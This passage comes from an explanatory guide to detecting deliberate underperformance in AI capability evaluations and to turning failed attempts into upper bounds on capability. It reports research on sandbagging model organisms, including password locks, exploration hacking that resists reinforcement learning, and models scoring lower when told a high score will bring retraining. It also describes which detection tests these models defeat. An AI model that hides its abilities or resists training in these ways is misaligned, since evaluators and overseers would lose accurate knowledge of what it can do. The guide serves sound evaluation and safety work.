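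Training on a different task worked only for the model that sandbagged broadly. After a single science demonstration, Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 at noughts and crosses. Oak gained almost nothing on the hacking challenges from training on other tasks, and the blue team took this as evidence that it was honest. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that unlocking can spread between tasks, but an evaluator can't count on this when a model hides one particular ability, so the demonstration has to show the same kind of task.

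Correct demonstrations are easy to get for coding but hard to get for some of the tests that matter most. For a dangerous task, somebody has to produce a correct solution, and for open-ended research there may be no agreed solution to show. Demonstrations from another model may also disrupt how a reasoning model works, which would lower its score for a reason other than deliberate underperformance.

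The result also comes from very few models. The two games used ten models and one blue team in total, and both sandbaggers in the final game were built from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. All the tests had clear right answers. Two successes in two attempts are weak evidence of reliability, since a method that works on only 22% of models would have about a 5% chance of succeeding both times. Greenblatt and colleagues found similar results with other models, which makes such a low success rate unlikely for password-locked models.

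It is much less certain that this would work as well on a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than a real sandbagger, which could adapt to the attempt. On the other hand, a real sandbagger might have to reason about when and how to fail, and a monitor that reads its reasoning could detect the sandbagging. The red team's training had removed the need for such reasoning.

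### Why honest models improve too

A jump in the score after training does not prove sandbagging, because honest models' scores also jump. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team continued to accuse it of sandbagging. The small reference model gained 10 points on part of the reasoning test. It gained just as much there after training on a coding demonstration, so a gain that spreads between tasks is not a sign of sandbagging either.

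Some of these gains come from ordinary under-elicitation, and others come from the test itself. The opponent at noughts and crosses always played the same way, so a model could repeat the moves it had seen in the demonstration, and most models' scores rose to nearly 100%. Luck probably contributed too, because the team kept whichever version scored highest on the test, which inflates a score just as picking the best of several prompts does.

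A demonstration can raise a sandbagging model's score by more than the sandbagging had lowered it. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking challenges by only 13 points, while the demonstration raised it by about 35. Attributing that whole increase to sandbagging would have overstated the sandbagging nearly threefold. The rest of the increase may have reflected ordinary under-elicitation, or the demonstration may have taught Oak something new.

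Training can also hide an ability by damaging it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding security flaws in code. Some of the models were briefly fine-tuned on a weaker model's answers to unrelated chat requests. The table shows the share of hard flaws each model found.

| Model | Before the training | After the training |
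|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 71% | 32% |
| Password-locked | 1% | 31% |

An evaluator who saw only the second row would conclude that the locked model can find about 31% of the flaws. The first row shows that the training removed the lock almost completely but also destroyed more than half of the underlying ability. To detect that loss, the evaluator needs an honest model that has gone through the same training. Finke and colleagues also built a harder model organism that resisted prompting, noise and light training but was unlocked by more training.

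### Cheaper tests

Fine-tuning needs access to the model's weights and a good demonstration, so researchers have looked for tests that need less. In 2024 Tice and colleagues proposed adding random noise to the weights. Noise usually lowers the score of a model that isn't sandbagging, but it may disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model fail, which raises its score.

Later tests have weakened this idea without refuting it. Taylor and colleagues compared the best score with noise to the score without it. The best score was 9% higher on average on tests where a model was sandbagging, but it was also 4% higher on tests where the model wasn't. In models that had merely been told to underperform, noise had roughly doubled the score. Finke and colleagues found that noise raised their password-locked model's score from 0.7% to 3.3% and the unmodified model's from 71% to 75%, but both changes are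 small enough to be due to chance. A rise in score is therefore a reason to investigate further only if it is large.

In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared several elicitation techniques on model organisms that were harder to unlock than the original password-locked ones. According to Taylor and colleagues, Hofstätter's team found that fine-tuning could recover the hidden ability even where directly adjusting the model's internal activity failed. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) reuses two of those model organisms and still treats fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as the strong standard method.

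Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests recovered hidden performance in their tests but not in the auditing game. When the blue team tried it there, refusals fell to almost zero and most scores went down. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the test. Interventions inside the model may yet work better, but *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) warns that the knowledge behind them could also help a bad actor train models that resist them.

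Some tests need only the model's answers. Psychologists who suspect that someone is faking a memory problem use multiple-choice questions, because a person who knows nothing will still get some right. Guessing on 100 four-option questions gives about 25 right answers. A score of 10 would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tests, so someone who scores 10 must know many of the answers and be avoiding them.

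*Below-Chance Blindness* looked for below-chance scores in small models that researchers had told to underperform. The models favoured particular positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. On four-option questions, a model that always picks option B scores about 25% if the right answers are evenly spread, the same as a model that doesn't know the answers and guesses. A score far below chance is still strong evidence of deliberate underperformance, but a score near chance doesn't rule it out. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* adds that a sufficiently capable model could also defeat tests based on answer patterns.

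Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for models that fail easy questions while passing hard ones. They used a safety benchmark and told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. When set to flag 10% of ordinary models, their method caught at least 80% of cases in which a model changed its behaviour only on selected questions. A model that holds back equally on every question can look like a weaker model, so they also compared its result on 40 questions with an earlier estimate of its ability. All these models were following instructions on a safety benchmark, so the 80% detection rate may not apply to capability tests.

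An evaluator can also ask the same questions with different stakes. *Propensities Please* describes a setup in which the prompt says that a high score will lead to the removal of dangerous abilities. It counts only questions that the same model had answered correctly without that warning, so ignorance is unlikely to explain a large drop. But a model that gets such questions right 80% of the time will miss a fifth of them on a second try even without the warning. The evaluator should therefore also rerun the questions without the warning and compare the two scores. Even a clear drop shows only that the model tends to underperform under such a threat, not that it underperformed in any earlier evaluation.

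### When training depends on the model's own attempts

Evaluators may use reinforcement learning when nobody can write a correct solution but a grader can recognise one. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored best. This works only if some attempts are better than others. If a model succeeds on 20% of attempts, a group of eight has an 83% chance of containing at least one success. If it succeeds on 0.1%, the chance is below 1%. When a model deliberately avoids good attempts, training has almost nothing to reinforce, and the evaluator sees the same flat curve that a model without the ability would produce.

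In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can resist training in this way. On one coding benchmark, when they only told a 14-billion-parameter model to underperform, it returned to its normal level within 100 training steps. A version they had trained to underperform stayed well below that level for more than 500 steps. On a second coding benchmark, the original model passed about 65% of the test cases. A version trained to underperform passed about 20%, and its score stayed flat during reinforcement learning. In a test of biology knowledge, another model organism got worse during training when its prompt marked the question as an evaluation, but improved on the same kind of question without the mark.

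Greenblatt and colleagues got their more encouraging results from simpler models that had no strategy for underperforming. Neither study settles how a frontier model would behave. Jang and colleagues used one family of models and one training method, and a stronger method might have recovered more.

Fine-tuning on correct examples still worked, because it doesn't depend on the model's own attempts. It fully restored performance on the second coding benchmark after about 100 steps, using examples generated by a smaller model and filtered for quality by the researchers. So an evaluator may not need a stronger model to write the examples, as long as somebody can pick out the good ones. An AI monitor could also tell these model organisms from honest but weak models, even from their final answers alone. Reinforcement learning was harder to resist when tests gave partial credit, so evaluators who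 rely on it should avoid all-or-nothing grading where they can.

Jang and colleagues also tested frontier models without training them, by describing a simulated training run in the prompt and varying how much they explained. Models told only that they were in training rarely underperformed to avoid being changed. When the prompt also included a motive and a strategy, accuracy fell by up to 58 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

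They conclude that current frontier models don't do this spontaneously. That seems slightly too reassuring, because in another experiment, 12 models found the information in files instead of the prompt, and an AI judge classed 17.9% of runs as this kind of resistance even when the files gave the least information. Many models reasoned about the training without acting on it, and no real training took place. The models are also several generations old, so the result may not describe today's frontier models.

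### An order of tests

Once the evaluator has ruled out short budgets, missing tools, refusals and broken graders, the remaining tests are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive. An "honest model" here means one that the evaluator has good reason to trust and that scores about the same as the suspected model.

| Test | Comparison it needs | If the suspect stands out | If it doesn't |
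|---|---|---|---|
| Look for odd patterns in existing answers | Ordinary models on the same questions, and the suspect's earlier results | Investigate further. A score far below chance shows that the model knows answers it isn't giving | Almost nothing follows |
| Change only the stakes described in the prompt | The suspect on the same questions with the plain prompt, run twice | The model underperforms under that incentive | It did not react to that incentive |
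| Add noise to the weights | An honest model with the same amounts of noise | Something may be suppressing the score | Almost nothing follows |
| Fine-tune on one or a few correct demonstrations of the task | An honest model with the same training, and a password-locked one | The original score was too low, for whatever reason | No hidden ability came to light. This counts for more if the training unlocked the password-locked model |
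| Use reinforcement learning if there are no demonstrations | The same two models | The original score was too low, for whatever reason | The model may lack the ability or may have resisted |

The honest model shows how much the training helps or harms a model that isn't hiding any capability, while the password-locked model is a check on whether the training can recover hidden capability at all. Outside evaluators who can't change a model's weights will have to ask the developer to run the last three tests, ideally with the evaluators watching.

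Suppose the suspect model from the start of this section rises from 24% to 57% after training on one demonstration, while the honest model rises from 25% to 33%. The evaluator can report 57% as the suspect model's score after that training, and can say that 24% understated its capability. The suspect model gained 25 points more than the honest one, which is a good reason to look for sandbagging but not enough to accuse the model of it, because the two models may have had different bad habits or may learn at different speeds. An accusation would need more direct evidence, such as written reasoning in which the model decides to fail, or scores that fall whenever the prompt gives the model a reason to avoid scoring well.

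If time is short, the evaluator should skip to fine-tuning and start with the ability that would be most dangerous to miss. With Oak, the blue team ran out of time before reaching the most important test.

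## From failed attempts to an upper bound

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task at the effort the evaluator used. Failures can't prove that the model is incapable of the task, because a better prompt, a larger budget or another hundred attempts might have worked. Even a score that has stopped rising with more tokens shows only that one set-up has stopped producing additional successes. But decisions about safeguards often depend on what a model can't do. For those decisions, failures can support an upper limit on the success rate, though only for the procedure and kind of task tested.

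### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails all 300 of 300 attempts. If its chance of success were 1% per attempt and the attempts were independent, it would fail all of them 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At a 2% chance, it would do so only 0.2% of the time. Rates above about 1% are therefore hard to reconcile with the result, and 1% is the 95% upper limit. For *n* failed attempts, the limit *p* solves

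(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a drug trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, also tells them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The formula doesn't account for that, so 300 recorded failures provide little information about a model if the grader rejects correct answers.

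Independence matters too. If the 300 attempts were 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, the repeats may add little information, and the 1% limit applies only to further attempts at those ten tasks. The limit on the share of similar tasks that the model can do is about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). If the attempts were at 300 different tasks, split equally between web security, cryptography and reverse engineering, the limit is 1% for the mixture but 3% for each field.

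Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often people will try. At 1% per attempt, someone who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. To keep that person's chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.005%, and the evaluator would need about 58,000 failures in a row to show that.

### One strong attempt or many weak ones

Improving the attempts can achieve things that adding more of them can't. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures a result by how far it shifts the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose a model produces harmful output on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. A run of 138 harmless answers halves the odds of the higher rate, and a run of 458 cuts them to a tenth. But if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 harmless answers lower the odds by only 23%.

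A procedure needs far fewer attempts if its success rate differs greatly between dangerous and safe models. If it succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% against a safe one, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 harmless answers to cut the odds as much if the dangerous model gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and the safe one 0.05%. A procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against both models cannot distinguish them, despite its high success rate.

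The same reasoning applies to a capability probe. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task, and the probe then fails. If the probe detects 90% of the tasks the model can do and records no false successes, the chance that the model can do this one falls to 9%. If it detects only half of them, the chance falls to 33%. A second failure by the same team with the same tools adds less evidence, because whatever caused the first attempt to fail will probably cause the second to fail too.

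Kaur makes a related point about models that recognise a test and deliberately fail it. Such a model's results all reflect the same decision, so further attempts can add only limited information. Three hundred failures would not establish an upper bound on what the model could do if it tried.

### How far tests fall short of the true level

The rule of three treats all tasks alike, but tests of dangerous abilities usually range from mild to severe. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this case by placing every test on a single scale of danger, *y*. A sensitivity function, *r*(*y*), describes how good the tests are at each level. The estimate of the AI model's level, *ŷ*, is the highest level that any test detects.

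For the estimate to come out at *ŷ* or lower, every test between *ŷ* and the true level has to miss. Divide that stretch of the scale into small steps of width Δ. The tests in one step detect the ability with probability of about *r* × Δ, so they miss it with probability 1 − *r* × Δ. Multiplying the misses together and letting the steps shrink gives

F(*ŷ*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *ŷ* to the true level

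F(*ŷ*) is the probability that the tests detect nothing above *ŷ*. If sensitivity is constant, the integral is *r* times the distance between the two levels. For a true level of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.5, the chance of detecting nothing above 9 is exp(−0.5 × 1) = 0.61. A developer with a danger threshold at 9 would therefore have a 61% chance of missing that the model had crossed it. The average shortfall is about 1/*r*, which is 2 here, so the tests would put the model at about 8 on average.

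| Constant sensitivity | Mean shortfall at a true level of 10 | Chance of missing a threshold at 9 | Chance of missing a threshold at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 78% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 61% | 8% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 14% | under 0.1% |

Bova and colleagues leave upper-bound estimates to future work, but on an open-ended scale their formula gives a simple one. With constant sensitivity *r*, the shortfall exceeds 3/*r* only 5% of the time, since exp(−3) is about 0.05. If the highest level detected is 8 and the sensitivity is 0.5, the 95% upper limit on the true level is 8 + 6 = 14. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 8, the limit rises to 38. The upper limit thus depends on how sensitive the tests are above the highest level detected. The tests have found nothing in this model above that level, so its results don't help estimate their sensitivity there.

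Tests that lose sensitivity at high capability levels can miss a threshold crossing, which is a reason to build tests well beyond the current estimate. In one example from Bova and colleagues, the threshold is at level 5 and the model's true level reaches 10. If test sensitivity drops to 0.1 at levels above 6, the chance of missing the crossing rises from just under 10% to about 40%. But a team that tests only around a distant threshold won't see the model approaching it, so they recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate and more severe ones.

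Real tests don't fit the model neatly. Its single scale can't describe an AI system that writes expert exploits but fails at simple laboratory planning, or one whose moderate abilities are dangerous in combination. The model also assumes no false successes, but a single one can inflate an estimate based on the highest level detected. If ten tests lie above the system's true level and each has a 5% chance of a false success, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will push the estimate too high.

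Sensitivity is also hard to measure. Bova and colleagues found that they couldn't easily translate the results of published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR into values of *r*. The formula is therefore better for showing how quickly a bound weakens than for calculating one for a real model.

### When elicitation limits the risk

A bound also needs an argument that the attempts were good enough. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what such an argument requires. It separates the danger that people get more out of a model than the test team did from the danger that the model does more in use than it did in the test. Ruling out the first takes one premise, and ruling out the second by fine-tuning takes three more.

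To rule out the first danger, the test team has to be at least as capable as the people it stands in for. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and surpass them in skill. Outsiders can roughly check this comparison of labour and expertise, although one specialist may know something that 100 generalists don't. No team can stand in for everyone who might download an open model. The comparison also goes out of date as people publish better methods. A developer can repeat the test with those methods, but this helps only while the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still restrict access.

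The argument for using fine-tuning against the second danger assumes that any underperformance on the test tasks would also appear on the training tasks. This is reasonable when there are many tasks and the evaluator splits them at random, but dangerous tasks are scarce. Redwood Research gives an example with ten tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on only one, there is a 50% chance that the training set doesn't include it. If it holds back on three, there is an 8% chance that the training set includes none of them. In the auditing game, training on other tasks failed to reveal Oak's hidden hacking ability for the same reason.

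Evaluators may make this worse by choosing training tasks unlike the test tasks, to avoid teaching the skill they want to measure. Demonstrations also have a subtler weakness, because the model continues somebody else's text during training but its own during the test. If it can tell the difference, it could imitate the demonstrations faithfully and still hold back in the test. Mixing human and model text irregularly within each demonstration would make the difference harder to exploit.

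The post also said that models at the time weren't capable enough to sandbag selectively, which would have made much of this worry unnecessary. That assessment is out of date now that GPT-6 Astra can underperform on instruction without being detected.

Training must also penalise underperformance. Demonstrations do this only if they are at least as good as the model's own best work, and human graders do it only if they can recognise good work. People can spend a week demonstrating a task that a model does in five minutes, so their demonstrations may remain good enough for some time. But their methods may not suit a model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did, and a model trained to copy the experts might do worse. The premise that training penalises underperformance is safer where a program can check the result,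 such as whether an exploit works, because nobody has to know the best method in advance.

Finally, training has to remove the behaviour it penalises. Redwood Research argues that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule like "do not refuse", which models learn from very few examples. The auditing game supports this, since one correct demonstration of the right task restored each sandbagging model's full performance. However, a model that holds back on one training task in a thousand loses almost no reward, so training may leave that habit in place. A model that learns over weeks of work may also have abilities that training on shorter tasks does not elicit.

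In reinforcement learning, a model can also avoid trying good strategies, as Jang and colleagues found. Redwood Research suggests telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. Experiments with model organisms can test such remedies, but only up to a level of ability that researchers have already seen.

If an evaluator is 90% sure of each of the four premises, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. For a closed model, the weakest premise is probably that underperformance would show up in training, because dangerous tasks are few and the model has the strongest incentive to underperform on them. Evaluators can strengthen this premise by writing more of the most dangerous tasks and training the model on some of them.

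### Reporting a range

Because the premises may fail by degrees, an evaluator should show how the result changes with them. In the example with 400 tasks, the corrected estimate was 53.4%, with a sampling interval of 44% to 63%. Two further assumptions turn it into an estimate of true capability:

capability = corrected estimate / (probe's detectability × (1 − share withheld))

Detectability here is the share of doable tasks that the probe would find if the model always tried. The share withheld is the fraction of those findable tasks that the model fails on purpose. Each cell below gives the estimate, followed by the figure calculated from the upper end of the sampling interval.

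| Probe's detectability | Nothing withheld | 10% withheld | 20% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53% (63%) | 59% (70%) | 67% (79%) |
| 85% | 63% (74%) | 70% (82%) | 79% (93%) |
| 70% | 76% (90%) | 85% (100%) | 95% (100%) |

Suppose the developer will add safeguards if capability exceeds 75%. With a detectability of 85%, the central estimate exceeds that threshold once the model withholds about 16% of the tasks. If the developer uses the upper end of the interval, withholding just over 1% is enough. The case for a release without safeguards is therefore fragile, and the developer could not have seen this from the 53.4% alone.

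Evaluators can estimate the probe's detectability from the overlap between two teams' results, preferably as a range because this method often overestimates it. If there is no good way to estimate the share withheld, the share at which the decision would change is more useful than a guess. Readers can then accept the central estimate if they think withholding 16% is far-fetched, or ask for more tests if they don't.

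The table treats each assumed value as exact and assumes that the model withholds the same share of every kind of task. If the decision concerns one dangerous ability, that ability needs its own table, because a model could withhold all of it and barely change the total.

### Margins that are too wide

A safety margin is the distance an evaluator leaves between the estimate and the danger threshold to allow for such errors. If it is too narrow, a developer may release a dangerous model without safeguards. But a margin that is too wide can delay useful models, make them refuse legitimate requests from doctors or security staff, and divert scarce experts from the models that most need attention. It can also discourage testing if developers expect every result to count against them.

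The right width depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, safeguards make sense once the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 1 in 20. If it is only four times as bad, the cutoff is 1 in 5. Nobody knows the exact ratio, but stating an estimate lets others challenge it.

Margins also accumulate when several people add them separately. Suppose a model's true capability is 50%. A test team raises that figure by a fifth to allow for weak elicitation, a reviewer raises the result by a fifth for possible sandbagging, and a committee raises it by another fifth to be safe. The figure is now 86%, and the people who use it may not know it includes any margin. Each allowance should appear once, with its reason.

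An upper limit can be high simply because there was too little testing. After ten failures and no successes, the limit is about 26%, which doesn't mean that the model probably succeeds 26% of the time. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that the rule of three can make side effects nobody has observed look more common than they are. Running more attempts addresses this problem. If the limits are so high that every model appears to cross the threshold, the evaluation can't separate safe models from dangerous ones.

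### What published claims leave out

An upper bound is useful only to readers who know which model it describes and how hard the evaluators tried. *Frontier Lag*, an audit that first appeared in May 2026, shows how often academic papers omit this information. It covers 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. An AI model extracted the details, and two people checked a sample. The figures below come from the papers whose full text was available to the audit, about a quarter of the total.

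| Detail | Share of relevant full texts that give it |
|---|---|
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Reporting is improving slowly. The share of papers that give every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026. Abstracts are worse. Of those on models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% mention whether it was on. An estimated 52.5% of all abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. Many papers identify the model only as "ChatGPT", a name that has covered very different models.

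A claim such as "AI fails at legal reasoning" amounts to an upper bound that omits the model, date and effort. Without those details, readers often can't judge how far a reported failure applies. The audit doesn't show that any particular result would change with a newer model or better elicitation, and it found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones.

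*Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist for ordinary evaluations, but an upper bound needs its assumptions stated too. It also helps to separate failed tests from uninformative ones. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on content moderation, recommends classifying results as "finding", "no finding" or "uninformative", and setting the boundaries between them before anyone sees the data. A capability team could decide beforehand that a probe is uninformative if it fails to unlock a password-locked model, or if more than a tenth of its runs crash.

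A short report of an upper bound should give:

- the exact model version, the dates of the test and whether safeguards were on
- the task set, the standard for success and how the team chose the tasks to probe
- the prompts, tools, scaffold, reasoning setting, token budget and number of attempts
- the counts of passes, failures and uninformative runs, and the rule for scoring cheating
- the corrected estimate and its sampling error
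- the assumed detectability of the probe and the assumed underperformance, with the evidence for each
- the value of each assumption at which the decision would change
- the date or event, such as a better scaffold, that should trigger a new test
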